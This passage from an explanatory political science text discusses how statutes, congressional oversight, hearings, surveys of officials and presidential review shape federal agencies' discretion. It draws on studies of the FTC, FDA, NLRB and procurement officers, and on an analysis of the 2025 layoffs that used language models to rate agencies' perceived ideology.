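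Conflict in these systems arises mainly when no party has a majority. Huber and colleagues had suggested that a minority government, which needs votes from its opponents, would face more conflict than a single-party majority, and that unstable cabinets would limit lawmakers' capacity to write detailed laws. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a summary of the book containing this research, the main results hold in both kinds of system: conflict and legislative capacity reduce discretion, and other means of control increase it.

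The notes also report that longer statutes contain more language about what an agency should do than about the procedures it should follow, especially in Europe. If so, word counts and the discretion index measure somewhat different things. A labour law could specify holiday entitlements at length yet contain few of the index's 14 constraints, most of which are procedural.

### Is a longer law a tighter one?

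A few words can restrict an agency severely. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that if Congress had set the limit for benzene in workplace air at one part per million, the labour secretary would have had little choice but to enforce it. Pages of general goals would have left the secretary far more discretion. A long law may also create a new programme and give an agency new powers.

Huber and colleagues tried to separate control from policy change by adjusting for the size of each state's Medicaid programme and for changes of party control in the 1994 elections. Their main results held. The method is more convincing for states legislating on one programme than for countries with different drafting traditions. Lawyers in one country may write out what those in another leave to existing codes, even if neither legislature intends to give officials more freedom.

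Lawmakers may also write detailed laws for reasons unrelated to agencies. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022) studied the laws of American states from 1965 to 2012 and found that more detailed legislation led to higher economic growth. They offer evidence that detail reduces legal uncertainty, which makes firms more willing to invest in business relationships. A legislature that wanted investment could therefore write detailed laws even if it trusted its agencies.

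The discretion index doesn't treat length as constraint, but it gives equal weight to provisions that differ greatly in importance. Suppose two laws delegate authority in half of their provisions. One requires an annual report from the agency, and the other forbids the agency to act without Congress's approval. Both contain one of the index's 14 constraints, so both score 0.46, although the agency in the second law cannot decide anything alone. Delegations also vary greatly in importance. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required industry to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to define "best". The index would count this provision once, the same as one that let officials choose a payment date.

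Newer measures of discretion use the grammar of statutes. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, developed software that breaks sentences into their grammatical parts to identify who is required, allowed or forbidden to do what. "The department shall publish its fees" and "The department may change its fees" have the same number of words, but only the second gives the department a choice. The software agreed with human coders more often than a simple search for words such as "shall" and "may" did, though it still made a fair number of mistakes.

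Vannoni and colleagues found that American state laws became more detailed after reforms made agencies more independent, and that state legislatures delegated more to governors under unified government. The second finding agrees with Epstein and O'Halloran's but comes from different legislatures and a different method, so the earlier result is less likely to be an accident of hand-coding or of the particular Congresses in the sample.

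All of these measures leave out bills that failed to pass. Under divided government, bills on the most divisive subjects may fail, so the laws that pass may concern subjects on which the two sides broadly agree. A comparison of enacted laws would then understate the effect of conflict. The bias could also run the other way if lawmakers got bills through by keeping the wording vague. Mayhew's finding that divided governments pass about as many important laws as unified ones does not settle this, because the laws may differ in subject.

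Mayhew's list also creates a selection problem. Lawmakers can restrict an agency through small amendments and spending bans that no newspaper would include in a year-end review. If they do this more often under divided government, a sample of major laws will miss part of the restriction.

### Conflict before and after a law passes

Statutory evidence suggests that conflict between lawmakers and the executive reduces an agency's discretion, whereas spatial models suggest that such conflict protects the agency by widening the gridlock interval. Huber and colleagues connect the two by arguing that lawmakers restrict an agency at the start because they foresee being unable to correct it later. Epstein and O'Halloran likewise argue that Congress may prefer tighter limits than its power to overrule an agency would provide.

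The two effects operate on different limits, since an agency can keep a policy only if the statute permits it and no new law will replace it. Suppose lawmakers who trust the executive allow any policy from 20 to 80 on the 100-point line, while those who distrust it allow only 40 to 50. Suppose also that the gridlock interval is 45 to 55 when the overseers mostly agree and 30 to 70 when they are divided.

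| When the law passed | Now | Statute permits | No new law can replace | Agency can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreement | 20–80 | 45–55 | 45–55 |
| Agreement | Division | 20–80 | 30–70 | 30–70 |
| Division | Division | 40–50 | 30–70 | 40–50 |
| Division | Agreement | 40–50 | 45–55 | 45–50 |

Division that arises after a broad law has passed gives the agency 40 points of room instead of 10. If the overseers were already divided when they wrote the law, the agency has 10 points, the same as under continuous agreement, but the statute limits it rather than the threat of a new law. A researcher who compared only agencies in the first and third rows would conclude that division made no difference.

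Lawmakers can restrict an agency by statute only if the executive signs the law. Suppose Congress wants 40, the president wants 70, and the agency will follow the president wherever the statute allows. If current policy is 10, perhaps because circumstances have changed, the president will sign a law that fixes policy at 40 because he prefers 40 to 10. If current policy is 60, he will veto that law, and the agency will continue under the old one. Lawmakers therefore tend to succeed in restricting the agency when both sides urgently need a new law, as they did in most states on Medicaid in 1995, while the executive tends to succeed in protecting the agency's discretion when one side can accept current policy.

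The age of the law also matters. A divided government can restrict an agency only through the laws it passes, and because it struggles to pass laws, it is less able to overturn what the agency does under existing ones. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can apply broad wording from 1970 to problems that nobody in that Congress had considered. An agency that works mainly under old, general statutes has the most to gain from division, while one that needs a new mandate or new powers may have to accept tight limits on them.

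Conflict between the two chambers should favour the agency both before and after a law passes. If the state results hold more widely, a split legislature writes looser instructions than one united against the executive, and it has more trouble agreeing on a correction. Epstein and O'Halloran found something similar inside Congress, where lawmakers delegated more when a committee's views differed from those of its party.

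## Records of agency decisions and of oversight

An agency's records show what it does within the limits that statutes set. They include the cases it brings, the inspections it carries out and the complaints it upholds. Since the early 1980s, political scientists have compared these records with politicians' views to find out whom agencies follow. The best-known dispute over this kind of evidence concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection laws.

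### The clash over the FTC

In the 1970s, the FTC sued the country's largest oil producers and cereal makers, tried to restrict advertising aimed at children, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians. By 1979 many people in Washington thought the agency was out of control, and senators criticised it at public hearings that September. Over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising, halted the most controversial investigations and added a legislative veto to its other curbs on the FTC's powers.

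Weingast and Moran disputed the popular view that Congress had finally regained control of a runaway agency. Congress had held few hearings on the FTC earlier in the decade, but they argued that this was equally consistent with congressional control, because Congress reserves hearings for punishing agencies that act against its wishes. In ordinary years, members reward cooperative agencies through the budget, influence appointments before formal confirmation, and rely on their staff's informal contacts with officials. Scholars call this theory congressional dominance.

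To test the theory, Weingast and Moran needed a record other than hearings, so they used the FTC's mix of cases. The commission enforces many laws and can decide how to divide its effort among them. These include the Truth-in-Lending Act, which protects consumers, and the older Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. If the FTC followed its overseers, it should have brought a larger share of its cases under consumer laws when the Senate subcommittee supervising it was more sympathetic to consumer activism.

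Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, measured senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100. These ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on Federal Trade Commission (FTC) matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the share of Truth-in-Lending cases in the FTC's caseload rose with the average rating of the Senate subcommittee overseeing the agency and with its chairman's rating. The share of Robinson-Patman cases fell as the subcommittee's average rating rose.

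After the 1976 election, the subcommittee lost almost all its experienced members. Only two of the six senators on it in 1977 had been there the year before. Its ratings then fell much faster than those of the whole Senate.

| Average liberalism rating | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |
| Whole Senate | 46 | 38 |

Weingast and Moran concluded that in 1979 new overseers were reversing their predecessors' policies. Most of the rules that caused anger that year had begun in Congress or under pressure from it, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticising the FTC for making rules too slowly. Michael Pertschuk became the FTC's chairman in 1977, just as congressional support for the agency began to disappear. He had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. The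 commission had many proceedings under way and could not change course at once, though Weingast and Moran accept that Pertschuk may also have been stubborn or short-sighted.

This explains why Congress punished policies that it had recently encouraged. But the statistical analysis ends in 1976, so it does not test whether the FTC's cases changed when the subcommittee did. The explanation also fits the dates poorly, because the new members were already in place in 1977, when the average rating was still 57. The fall to 26 must have come from later changes in membership or from the same senators voting differently.

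### Other explanations for the same cases

Two critics replied in letters to Regulation, the magazine that had published the 1982 article. Paul Chassy of Catholic University's law school argued that the FTC brought fewer Robinson-Patman cases because Paul Rand Dixon had left the chairmanship, and fewer consumer protection cases because it had begun to write general rules instead of pursuing firms one at a time. He added that Congress, if anything, wanted the FTC to return to individual cases. Chassy also doubted that a general liberalism rating could measure a senator's attitude to the FTC. The subcommittee's new chairman, Wendell Ford, for example, had a low rating but a good record on consumer protection.

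Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House and looked mostly at a single Senate subcommittee. Turnover on that subcommittee coincided with more sophisticated business lobbying, discontent with the FTC across the political spectrum and changing public attitudes to regulation. Such changes can affect senators and commissioners at the same time. The FTC's cases would then follow the subcommittee's ratings even if no commissioner cared what the subcommittee thought.

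Weingast and Moran answered in the same magazine that enterprising officials are essential to congressional control. Officials think of many new policies, but only those that please the constituents of the relevant subcommittee's members survive. This makes the theory harder to test, because a policy inside the gridlock interval can survive whether or not it pleases those constituents.

Terry Moe made a broader attack in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his article, he argued that scholars of congressional dominance had assumed that Congress controls agencies and illustrated how it might do so, without giving a reason to expect it. Members of Congress have little incentive to correct an agency unless the issue matters to voters. Fire alarms therefore enforce only the outer limits on agencies, and Moe asked how wide those limits are. He also asked whose wishes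 count as those of Congress, since the committee, the whole chamber and the majority party may want different things.

Weingast and Moran had partly conceded this last point. They thought that agencies served their subcommittees well, but that the subcommittees could be quite unrepresentative of Congress. By their account, the FTC could have obeyed its subcommittee and still drifted from what the Senate as a whole wanted.

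Moe also thought Congress had weak tools for controlling agencies. New laws and budget cuts need wide agreement, cuts further weaken enforcement when an agency already enforces a law too little, and Congress usually accepts the president's choice of agency leaders.

In Moe's account of the FTC, the president played a much larger part. For years, politicians had used the commission to give jobs to their supporters, and nobody expected it to do much. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed the patronage staff and made the agency active. Congress went along, although many members did not want to lose the jobs. Moe also argued that the statistical results were spurious. Chassy had likewise pointed out that the FTC's activist staff served under Nixon's appointees and that its Republican leaders had lobbied for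 stronger consumer laws.

Nixon was a Republican and the subcommittee's leaders were Democrats, but both wanted a more active FTC, so researchers cannot use case records from those years to separate the president's influence from the subcommittee's. The case also shows that party control can be a poor measure of disagreement over a particular agency. The FTC's overseers broadly agreed about it under Nixon, when government was divided, and the clash began in 1979, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers.

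### Several influences on one agency

In *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, Moe (1985) studied the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between workers and employers and has several overseers. He found that presidents, congressional committees, courts, the board's staff, the people who bring complaints and the state of the economy all affected the board's decisions.

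These influences are hard to separate because people adjust to one another. According to *Moe*, Wikisum's notes on this earlier article, someone files a complaint, the staff decide whether it deserves a vote, and if it does, the board's five members vote on it. Workers and employers consider the board's likely decision before they file, and when the board favours labour, the staff send it more complaints from labour.

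A record of votes can hide a large change in policy. Suppose workers have 100 grievances, ranked from 1 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). A sympathetic board would uphold any grievance ranked above 40, while a hostile board would uphold only those ranked above 70. If workers know these thresholds and file only the complaints they would win, they will file 60 under the sympathetic board and 30 under the hostile one. Both boards will uphold every complaint they receive, but half as many workers will get a remedy under the hostile board. A researcher could count complaints instead, but their number also depends on unemployment, inflation and union membership.

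Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies from late in Jimmy Carter's presidency to early in Ronald Reagan's. They looked for responses to new appointees, budget changes, legislation, reorganisation and signals from Congress. All seven agencies responded to politicians, and appointments had the most influence.

*Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) includes a case in which an appointee changed policy without any new law. Enforcement at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, fell drastically after Reagan's appointee Michael Connolly took charge of the general counsel's office and told the staff to do less. Congress had not changed the commission's authority, and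 the commission had not changed its formal enforcement rules.

Reagan's party held the Senate, but Democrats held the House. The House could block a new law, but it could not make his appointees enforce existing ones vigorously. The overseers' disagreement therefore gave discretion to his appointees rather than to the career staff.

The seven agencies Wood and Waterman studied all went through the same change of president, so they are not independent tests. A national event in those years could have affected several of them at once. If output changed when a new agency head arrived and not when public opinion shifted, the apparent effect of appointments is harder to attribute to a general trend.

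Career officials could still resist. Wikisum's *Wood* summarises Wood's 1988 study of how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the clean air laws. Reagan's campaign against the agency reduced regulation for a while, but Wood concluded that the older view of agencies as independent and the newer view of politicians as in control were both partly right. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* notes that Wood and Waterman wanted researchers to move on to studying the conditions that help or limit political control. Researchers have made little progress on this, probably because they would need data on many things at once, including officials' expertise and their political support outside the agency.

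### When a committee protects an agency

Shipan tested one such condition, the relative positions of the agency, its committee and the whole chamber. He used records of monitoring by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and much of the food supply. According to Wikisum's *Shipan*, he counted the FDA's investigations over several decades, treated a higher number as a sign of more liberal policy, and grouped the years by which overseers were expected to constrain the agency.

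In his committee model, policy can become more lenient when the chamber comes to want stricter policy. This unusual result applies to an agency that wants stricter policy than its committee will protect. The strictest policy such an agency can hold is 2C − F, where C is the committee's ideal point and F is the chamber median's. With the committee at 60, this limit falls from 80 to 75 if the chamber moves up from 40 to 45. The chamber's amendments would then leave policy closer to what the committee wants, so the committee is willing to release a bill even when the agency's policy is less strict.

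| The agency's ideal point | Predicted influence on policy | Shipan's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the range the committee protects, on the committee's side | Policy moves with the committee and against the chamber | As predicted |
| Inside the range the committee protects | Neither constrains the agency, but the president can influence it through appointments | Policy moves weakly with the president |
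| On the opposite side of the chamber from the committee | Policy moves with the chamber | Policy moves strongly with the chamber |

The negative effect of the chamber is the most impressive of these results, because a simpler theory of congressional control would predict the opposite. The rest of the evidence is weaker. An increase in investigations may reflect more unsafe products or a larger staff rather than a stricter policy. According to the student notes, the regression based on the theory also fits the data little better than an ordinary one, so other variables may account for most of the variation. Sorting the years into three groups leaves fewer observations for each prediction.

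Shipan's model offers another way to read the FTC dispute. This reading makes the strong assumption that the liberalism ratings measure positions on regulation, and it leaves out the House and the president. In 1977, with the subcommittee at 57 and the Senate at 46, an activist FTC could have kept any policy up to 68 in place. By 1979 the subcommittee was at 26 and the Senate at 38, and the subcommittee would have released a bill against any policy stricter than 38. The strictest policy the FTC could keep in place therefore fell by 30 points, although the Senate had moved by only 8.

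On this reading, the FTC may not have been following the subcommittee's instructions before 1977. It could have pursued its own aims while the subcommittee protected it from the chamber, and lost that protection when the members changed. Weingast and Moran would still be right that the subcommittee mattered a great deal, but the agency may have had more discretion than they thought.

### What hearings change

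Hearing records allow a more direct test of one means of oversight. Feinstein begins with a road safety case. In 2000, after failed Firestone tires had killed more than 100 people, Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers by mid-2002. The agency's new leaders, who were friendlier to industry, delayed the work. A House subcommittee criticised the administrator at a hearing in 2002, and nine months later the agency finished the first phase.

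The agency might have finished the work anyway, so Feinstein compared many cases with and without hearings. He collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of agencies in inspectors' reports, lists of top challenges from the Government Accountability Office (which audits agencies for Congress), and newspaper editorials. For each one, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing within a year and whether the criticism reappeared the following year.

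Agencies commit 656 infractions in an average year, and 239 of them continue or recur the following year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent another 47 from recurring. He describes the effect both as an 18.5 per cent fall in the likelihood of recurrence and as a change in 18.5 per cent of cases. These are different quantities. If 40 of every 100 infractions would otherwise recur, a relative fall of 18.5 per cent leaves about 33, while a fall of 18.5 percentage points leaves about 22.

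His annual figures fit a fall in percentage points better than a relative fall. On that reading, preventing 47 recurrences would take hearings on about 250 infractions a year, rather than the nearly 600 needed if the fall were relative. House and Senate committees together hold roughly 300 hearings critical of agencies in a typical year, though one hearing can cover several infractions.

Either effect is large for a tool that needs no new law. However, an infraction can disappear from the data because editorial writers lost interest rather than because the agency changed. The opposite error can occur if a hearing attracts journalists who continue the criticism. The data also omit anything officials avoided doing for fear of a hearing, so the total effect of oversight may be larger than Feinstein's estimate.

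The 18.5 per cent figure covers only the hearings that committees chose to hold, and committees do not choose their targets at random. Feinstein found that they were most likely to hold hearings when the positions of Congress, the committee and the agency made new legislation a credible threat. A committee whose views differ from those of its chamber may ignore an infraction because a hearing could lead to a law it dislikes. The subcommittee that criticised the highway agency in 2002 also oversaw the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearings on the commission that year despite extensive criticism from consumer groups.

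Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one committee's reluctance does not prevent oversight. Gailmard's model, in which each committee leaves the work to the others, suggests the opposite. The two conclusions differ partly because Gailmard's committees share the same aims and are tempted to save effort, while Feinstein's have different views, so one may be willing to investigate an agency that another protects.

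Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, suggest that hearings can hurt an agency even when no bill will follow. They studied the EPA's 1997 decision to tighten its limits on smog and soot, when a Republican Congress faced President Clinton, a Democrat. They argue that legislators who challenge an agency mostly threaten its reputation, by embarrassing or berating its officials in public, which does not require a majority. If Hall and Miler are right, deadlock weakens hearings less than Feinstein's theory implies.

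Hall and Miler interviewed lobbyists on both sides of the smog rules and compared their efforts with what legislators did. Lobbyists concentrated on legislators who already agreed with them and gave them the facts and staff work they needed to question or defend the agency. This help made sympathetic legislators more likely to intervene. Business groups had an advantage over public interest groups, though not because of their campaign contributions. A long and hostile hearing may therefore be evidence that an industry has capable lobbyists, but weak evidence of what Congress would enact. In this case Clinton approved the rules.

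The number of hearings is also a poor measure of conflict between Congress and the president. Earlier studies found that committees hold more hearings under divided government, when they have more to criticize. MacDonald and McGrath examined hearings from 1946 to 2010 and found as many in the first session of unified government after a period of division as under divided government. They used a second set of data, from 1999 to 2011, to identify the agency at each hearing, and found that committees in these first sessions concentrated on agencies whose political leanings were close to their own.

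MacDonald and McGrath explain the bursts as attempts to undo what agencies did under the previous president. Under divided government, an agency that dislikes a committee's instructions can follow the president instead. Once the committee's own party takes the White House, new appointees have reason to cooperate. In 1993, for example, Democratic committees gained Democratic agency heads after 12 years of Republican presidents. By Krehbiel's estimates, the gridlock interval did not shrink that year, but committees could ask friendly officials to change policy without a new law.

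If this explanation is right, some of the freedom that agencies gain from division lasts only until the next election. But MacDonald and McGrath did not measure what the agencies did after these hearings, and they say they cannot show definitively that the hearings changed policy. Committees may also call friendly officials to praise them or to help a new president publicise his plans.

### Following an overseer at a distance

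Most of these studies ask whether an agency's decisions change when its overseers do. An agency can respond to such changes and still drift far from the original bargain. Suppose the bargain set policy at 45, and the House, Senate and president now prefer 30, 50 and 70. An agency that prefers 85 will set policy at 70. If a new president prefers 60, the agency will have to move to 60. A researcher would find that the agency follows the president exactly, although it has used all the discretion that its overseers' disagreement allowed, setting policy first 25 points from the bargain and then 15.

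An agency that wants 55 would set policy at 55 under both presidents, only 10 points from the bargain. Judged by its responsiveness to the president, it would appear more independent than the other agency, even though it has drifted less.

Wood and Waterman's seven responsive agencies may therefore have been faithful agents, or they may have been pushing the limits of what their overseers would tolerate. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from counts of cases and inspections, because the counts are not on the same scale as politicians' views. For example, no particular number of Truth-in-Lending cases corresponds to a subcommittee rating of 57.

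## Surveys and measured preferences of officials

To test the spatial models, researchers need to place officials and politicians on a common scale. Counts of cases and inspections do not provide one, but a survey can if officials state their positions on measures that legislators have already voted on.

### Officials as voters on bills

Researchers long relied on rough substitutes for direct measures of officials' preferences. Some classified an agency by the party that controlled government when it was created. The Office of Personnel Management, created under unified Democratic control, would then count as more liberal than the EPA, created under Nixon. Others used the current president's party, which gives all of that president's agencies the same position. Experts can rate individual agencies as liberal or conservative, but their ratings are not on the same scale as votes in Congress.

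Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2012), in *Separated Powers in the United States*, instead asked federal executives how they would have voted on 14 questions that came before Congress in 2006, seven from each chamber. In the winter of 2007–08 they sent a survey to 7,448 administrators and programme managers, both career officials and political appointees, and a third of them replied. The researchers chose questions that were easy to understand and avoided those that concerned the executives' own work, because those answers might reflect an agency's dealings with Congress.

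Votes can place people on a line because each bill divides them at some point. Suppose four bills divide legislators at 20, 40, 60 and 80, with those above each point voting yes. An official who would have supported the first two bills and opposed the others belongs between 40 and 60. Real votes don't fit this pattern exactly, so the researchers used a statistical model to find the most likely positions, with higher numbers being more conservative. They put the House and Senate on the same scale using four conference reports, the compromise texts that both chambers vote on, and placed President George W. Bush by his public positions on bills.

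| Group, 2005–06 | Median ideal point |
|---|---|
| House Democrats | −1.02 |
| Senate Democrats | −0.71 |
| Career executives | −0.05 |
| Whole Senate | 0.22 |
| Political appointees | 0.30 |
| Whole House | 0.34 |
| Senate Republicans | 0.73 |
| President Bush | 0.85 |
| House Republicans | 0.86 |

In the simplest spatial model, these figures give a gridlock interval from 0.22 to 0.85. An agency that shared the median appointee's views could set policy at its own ideal point, while one that shared the median career executive's views would have to move up to 0.22. The filibuster may have given the second agency more room by extending the interval further left. Republicans had 55 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so a bill to move policy to the right also needed some Democratic votes. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency that year, but the overseers' preferences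 were still far apart.

Agencies under the same president also differed greatly in ideology. Executives in the military services and the Department of Homeland Security were among the most conservative, and those in the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were among the most liberal. A study that measures conflict only by divided government does not capture this variation.

An agency's estimated position also depends on how its members' views are weighted. The researchers first gave every respondent equal weight, then weighted appointees and career staff by how much influence respondents thought each group had over policy. On average, appointees received a weight of 0.56. For an agency with typical appointees and career staff, in the same proportions as the whole sample, equal weighting gives a position of about −0.05 and influence weighting gives about 0.16. That difference is larger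 than the distance between the House and Senate medians, so the choice of weighting could determine whether an agency appears to be inside the gridlock interval.

Clinton and colleagues used their agency positions to test Gailmard and Patty's model, in which a legislature may give more discretion to a somewhat distant agency so that its officials have a reason to become experts. They matched 208 laws from the 2005–06 Congress to the responsible agencies and treated longer laws as allowing less discretion. With equal weighting, their estimates imply that laws were shortest for agencies about 0.5 from the House median and longer for agencies that were closer or further away, which goes against the ally principle. The size of the effect is unclear, because the article's small reported percentage changes do not match its coefficients, and a law's length is an uncertain guide to discretion.

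The method's main weakness is that the 14 votes measure general politics. An EPA official who sides with Democrats on taxes may still want a moderate limit on smog. The researchers also caution that executives would not necessarily act on their answers if they had the power to make policy.

### More committees, less influence

Executives can also report who influences their agency. The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to give one committee in each chamber responsibility for homeland security. Congress instead let 108 committees and subcommittees oversee the new Department of Homeland Security. Scholars disagreed about whether extra committees would strengthen or weaken Congress.

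Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested these views using the same survey, with answers from 2,225 executives in 128 agencies and bureaus. At the time, Democrats controlled Congress and Bush was in his second term. Executives rated the influence of congressional committees and of the White House on a five-point scale. The difference between the two ratings could range from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House). Executives also reported how many committees actively oversaw their agency, with options from none, 1–2 and 3–4 up to nine or more.

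Where executives reported more committees, they also thought the White House had more influence relative to Congress. Across agencies, each step up the committee scale was associated with a rise of 0.22 in the White House's relative influence, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was equivalent to the difference between giving both branches "a good bit" of influence and giving the president "a good bit" but Congress only "some". Comparing the White House with the Democratic majority instead of the committees produced much the same result, so party leaders do not seem to have made up for Congress's lower relative influence.

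Differences between agencies might explain this pattern. An agency with many different tasks may attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to follow, and a president's priorities may attract attention from everyone. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the number of policy areas an agency covered, its place on Bush's agenda, its ideology and its legal form. They also compared executives within the same agency, which removes influences shared by all its staff. In that comparison, each step was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. The smaller figure suggests that differences between agencies account for part of the original relationship, but one executive's guess is also less reliable than an agency's average, which would weaken the result.

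Clinton and colleagues found little sign that committees had multiplied in response to a strong president. Executives who said that White House involvement was increasing did not report more committees, and in the short term the chambers' rules largely fix which committees oversee an agency.

Additional committees might weaken Congress for several reasons. They may leave the work to one another, as in Gailmard's model, or find it slow and difficult to coordinate even when they agree. They may also want different things, the explanation closest to the spatial models. To compare these explanations, the researchers used executives' answers about which committees mattered most to their work. In the 30 agencies with enough responses, executives named 11 committees on average, from 3 for the National Labor Relations Board to 21 for the Department of Agriculture. In 25 of the 30, at least one committee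 lay on each side of the agency's ideal point, so some committee would probably oppose a move in either direction.

When the researchers controlled for both factors, the number of committees predicted congressional influence but the spread of the committees' views did not. This suggests that the explanation is free riding or coordination rather than conflicting demands. But the test is weak because it covers only 30 agencies, nearly all of which had both many committees and conflicting ones. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the explanations.

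Even a firm answer would not show that these agencies had more freedom. A score of 0 could come from an executive who thought Congress and the White House both had a great deal of influence, or from one who thought neither had any, and only the second describes an independent agency. The results show a shift in influence from one overseer to another. They cannot show what unified control would have changed, because every response dates from a single period of divided government.

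The ratings are also perceptions. Executives may notice influence that leaves no public record, such as a phone call from committee staff or a plan that nobody proposed because Congress would have objected. But they may also give higher ratings to the overseer they deal with most. That should have made executives overseen by many committees report more congressional influence, but they reported less, so this bias probably does not explain the main finding. It is harder to rule out that executives underrate the president's influence. An appointee who shares the president's aims receives few instructions that he would resist, and may not count his own appointment as influence. Leaving appointees out did not change the result, but career staff may also mistake an appointee's decisions for the agency's own.

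### The same official under two presidents

Personnel and contract records avoid some of these problems. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal employees to voter registration records for 1997 to 2019 and identified the party leanings of almost two million people. Democrats made up about 80 per cent of political appointees under Democratic presidents and about 30 per cent under Republican ones. The Democratic share of career civil servants hardly changed with the president. Career protections largely prevented presidents from replacing these officials, so at any given time many of them worked for an administration of the other party.

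The researchers then studied procurement officers, who buy services and building work for the government and monitor the suppliers. Their sample covered 15,187 officers and over a million contracts between 2004 and 2019, outside the Defense Department. They measured each contract's cost overrun as:

(actual cost − initial cost) / initial cost

The design compares each officer's overruns before and after the presidency changes parties. Suppose overruns rise by 2 percentage points overall when a Democrat succeeds a Republican. A Democratic officer's average rises from 19 to 20 per cent, and a Republican officer's from 18 to 21. The Democrat did 1 point better than the general trend after gaining a president of the same party, and the Republican did 1 point worse after losing one. Sharing the president's party therefore lowers overruns by 1 point in this example. A permanent difference in ability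 between the two officers cannot produce this result, because it would affect each officer's average equally before and after the change.

The actual estimate was similar. Overruns averaged 18.6 per cent of a contract's initial value and were 1.1 points lower when the officer and president belonged to the same party, a reduction of about 6 per cent. On a 1 million dollar contract, the difference is about 11,000 dollars. The reduction was 1.8 points for contracts of at least 25,000 dollars, and too small to distinguish from zero for cheaper ones. Longer contracts also had shorter delays. The cost effect was about the same size in samples spanning the change from Bush to Obama and the change from Obama to Trump, so it does not seem to come from one party's officials or from hostility to one president.

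Officers who disagree with a president could cause overruns by putting in less effort or by deliberately obstructing his policies. Spenkuch and colleagues favour loss of morale as the explanation. They found no sign that misaligned officers received more work or harder contracts, and promotion did not depend more on performance when officers and presidents shared a party. They also used over five million responses to an annual survey of federal employees. The survey is anonymous and does not record party, so they estimated each respondent's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. Respondents more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their department's mission under Democratic presidents.

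This survey evidence is indirect, and people may say they work harder for a president they like without doing so. The effect is concentrated in complex contracts, but this could reflect either lower effort or sabotage, since those contracts depend more on an officer's effort and also make obstruction easier to hide. Still, sabotage seems less likely to explain small overruns across such a wide range of contracts. An officer who wanted to stop a programme might also try to end its contracts early, but the researchers found no clear effect on terminations.

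If low effort causes the extra cost, it is slack rather than drift. Procurement officers may have little policy to change. Officials who write rules or choose which firms to prosecute have more opportunity to pursue their own aims, and contract costs are little help in judging whether they do. The study also measures disagreement only with the president. It does not test whether the effect changes when the officer's own party controls Congress, so it does not show whether divided overseers matter.

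### Perceived ideology and the layoffs of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of federal employees through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative it set up that January. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu 2025) describes an analysis by the political scientist Adam Bonica that used a 2014 survey of over 1,500 federal executives. Bonica found that agencies the executives perceived as liberal were more likely to have layoffs, even after he controlled for budget and staff size.

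The 2014 ratings were old, but respondents to a new survey might have changed their view of agencies they knew had lost staff. Wu therefore asked three language models released before the layoffs which of two agencies people perceive as more liberal, for every pair among 123 agencies. The resulting scores correlated with the 2014 ratings at 0.80 to 0.90 and also predicted the layoffs recorded up to May 2025. The models' training data may have included articles that used the earlier survey, so their agreement with it is not fully independent confirmation.

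These results fit the view that an agency whose aims seem far from the president's is at risk of cuts when he can act without Congress. But they are correlations, and an agency's reputation depends on its mission as well as its staff. The administration may have wanted to shrink environmental or consumer programmes regardless of what their employees believed. The scores also rank agencies only against one another, so they cannot show whether an agency was inside the gridlock interval before the cuts.

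## Presidential control through review, appointment and removal

Layoffs are a crude way to change what an agency does. Presidents more often review draft regulations, choose agency heads and, where the law allows, dismiss them. None of these steps needs a new statute, so the gridlock interval does not protect an agency against them.

In the earlier example, the House wants policy at 30, the Senate at 50 and the president at 70, so no new law can replace a policy between 30 and 70. If existing rules keep policy at 45, where the original bargain left it, and the agency's head wants 35, she can rewrite the rules to move it there. The new rules will stand because the House prefers 35 to anything higher and would block any bill to raise it.

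### Reviewing draft rules

Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required executive agencies to send draft rules to the White House budget office before publishing them. For major rules, agencies also had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs, as far as the statute allowed. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 kept the system but limited it to significant rules, such as those likely to affect the economy by 100 million dollars or more a year. It gave the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs 90 days to complete most reviews. Neither order required independent agencies to submit rules for review. Several commissioners usually lead each of these agencies, and a president could traditionally dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

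Review gives the president nearly a veto over new rules. If the head at 35 submits a draft that would lower policy from 45, the president prefers the existing rules, and his office can keep policy at 45 by holding the draft or sending it back. But the office cannot issue the stricter rule he wants, and if the head submits nothing, it has nothing to review. Review helps the president more when he and the head want to move policy in the same direction. A head at 85 would accept changes that bring her draft down to 70, since the alternative is to stay at 45.

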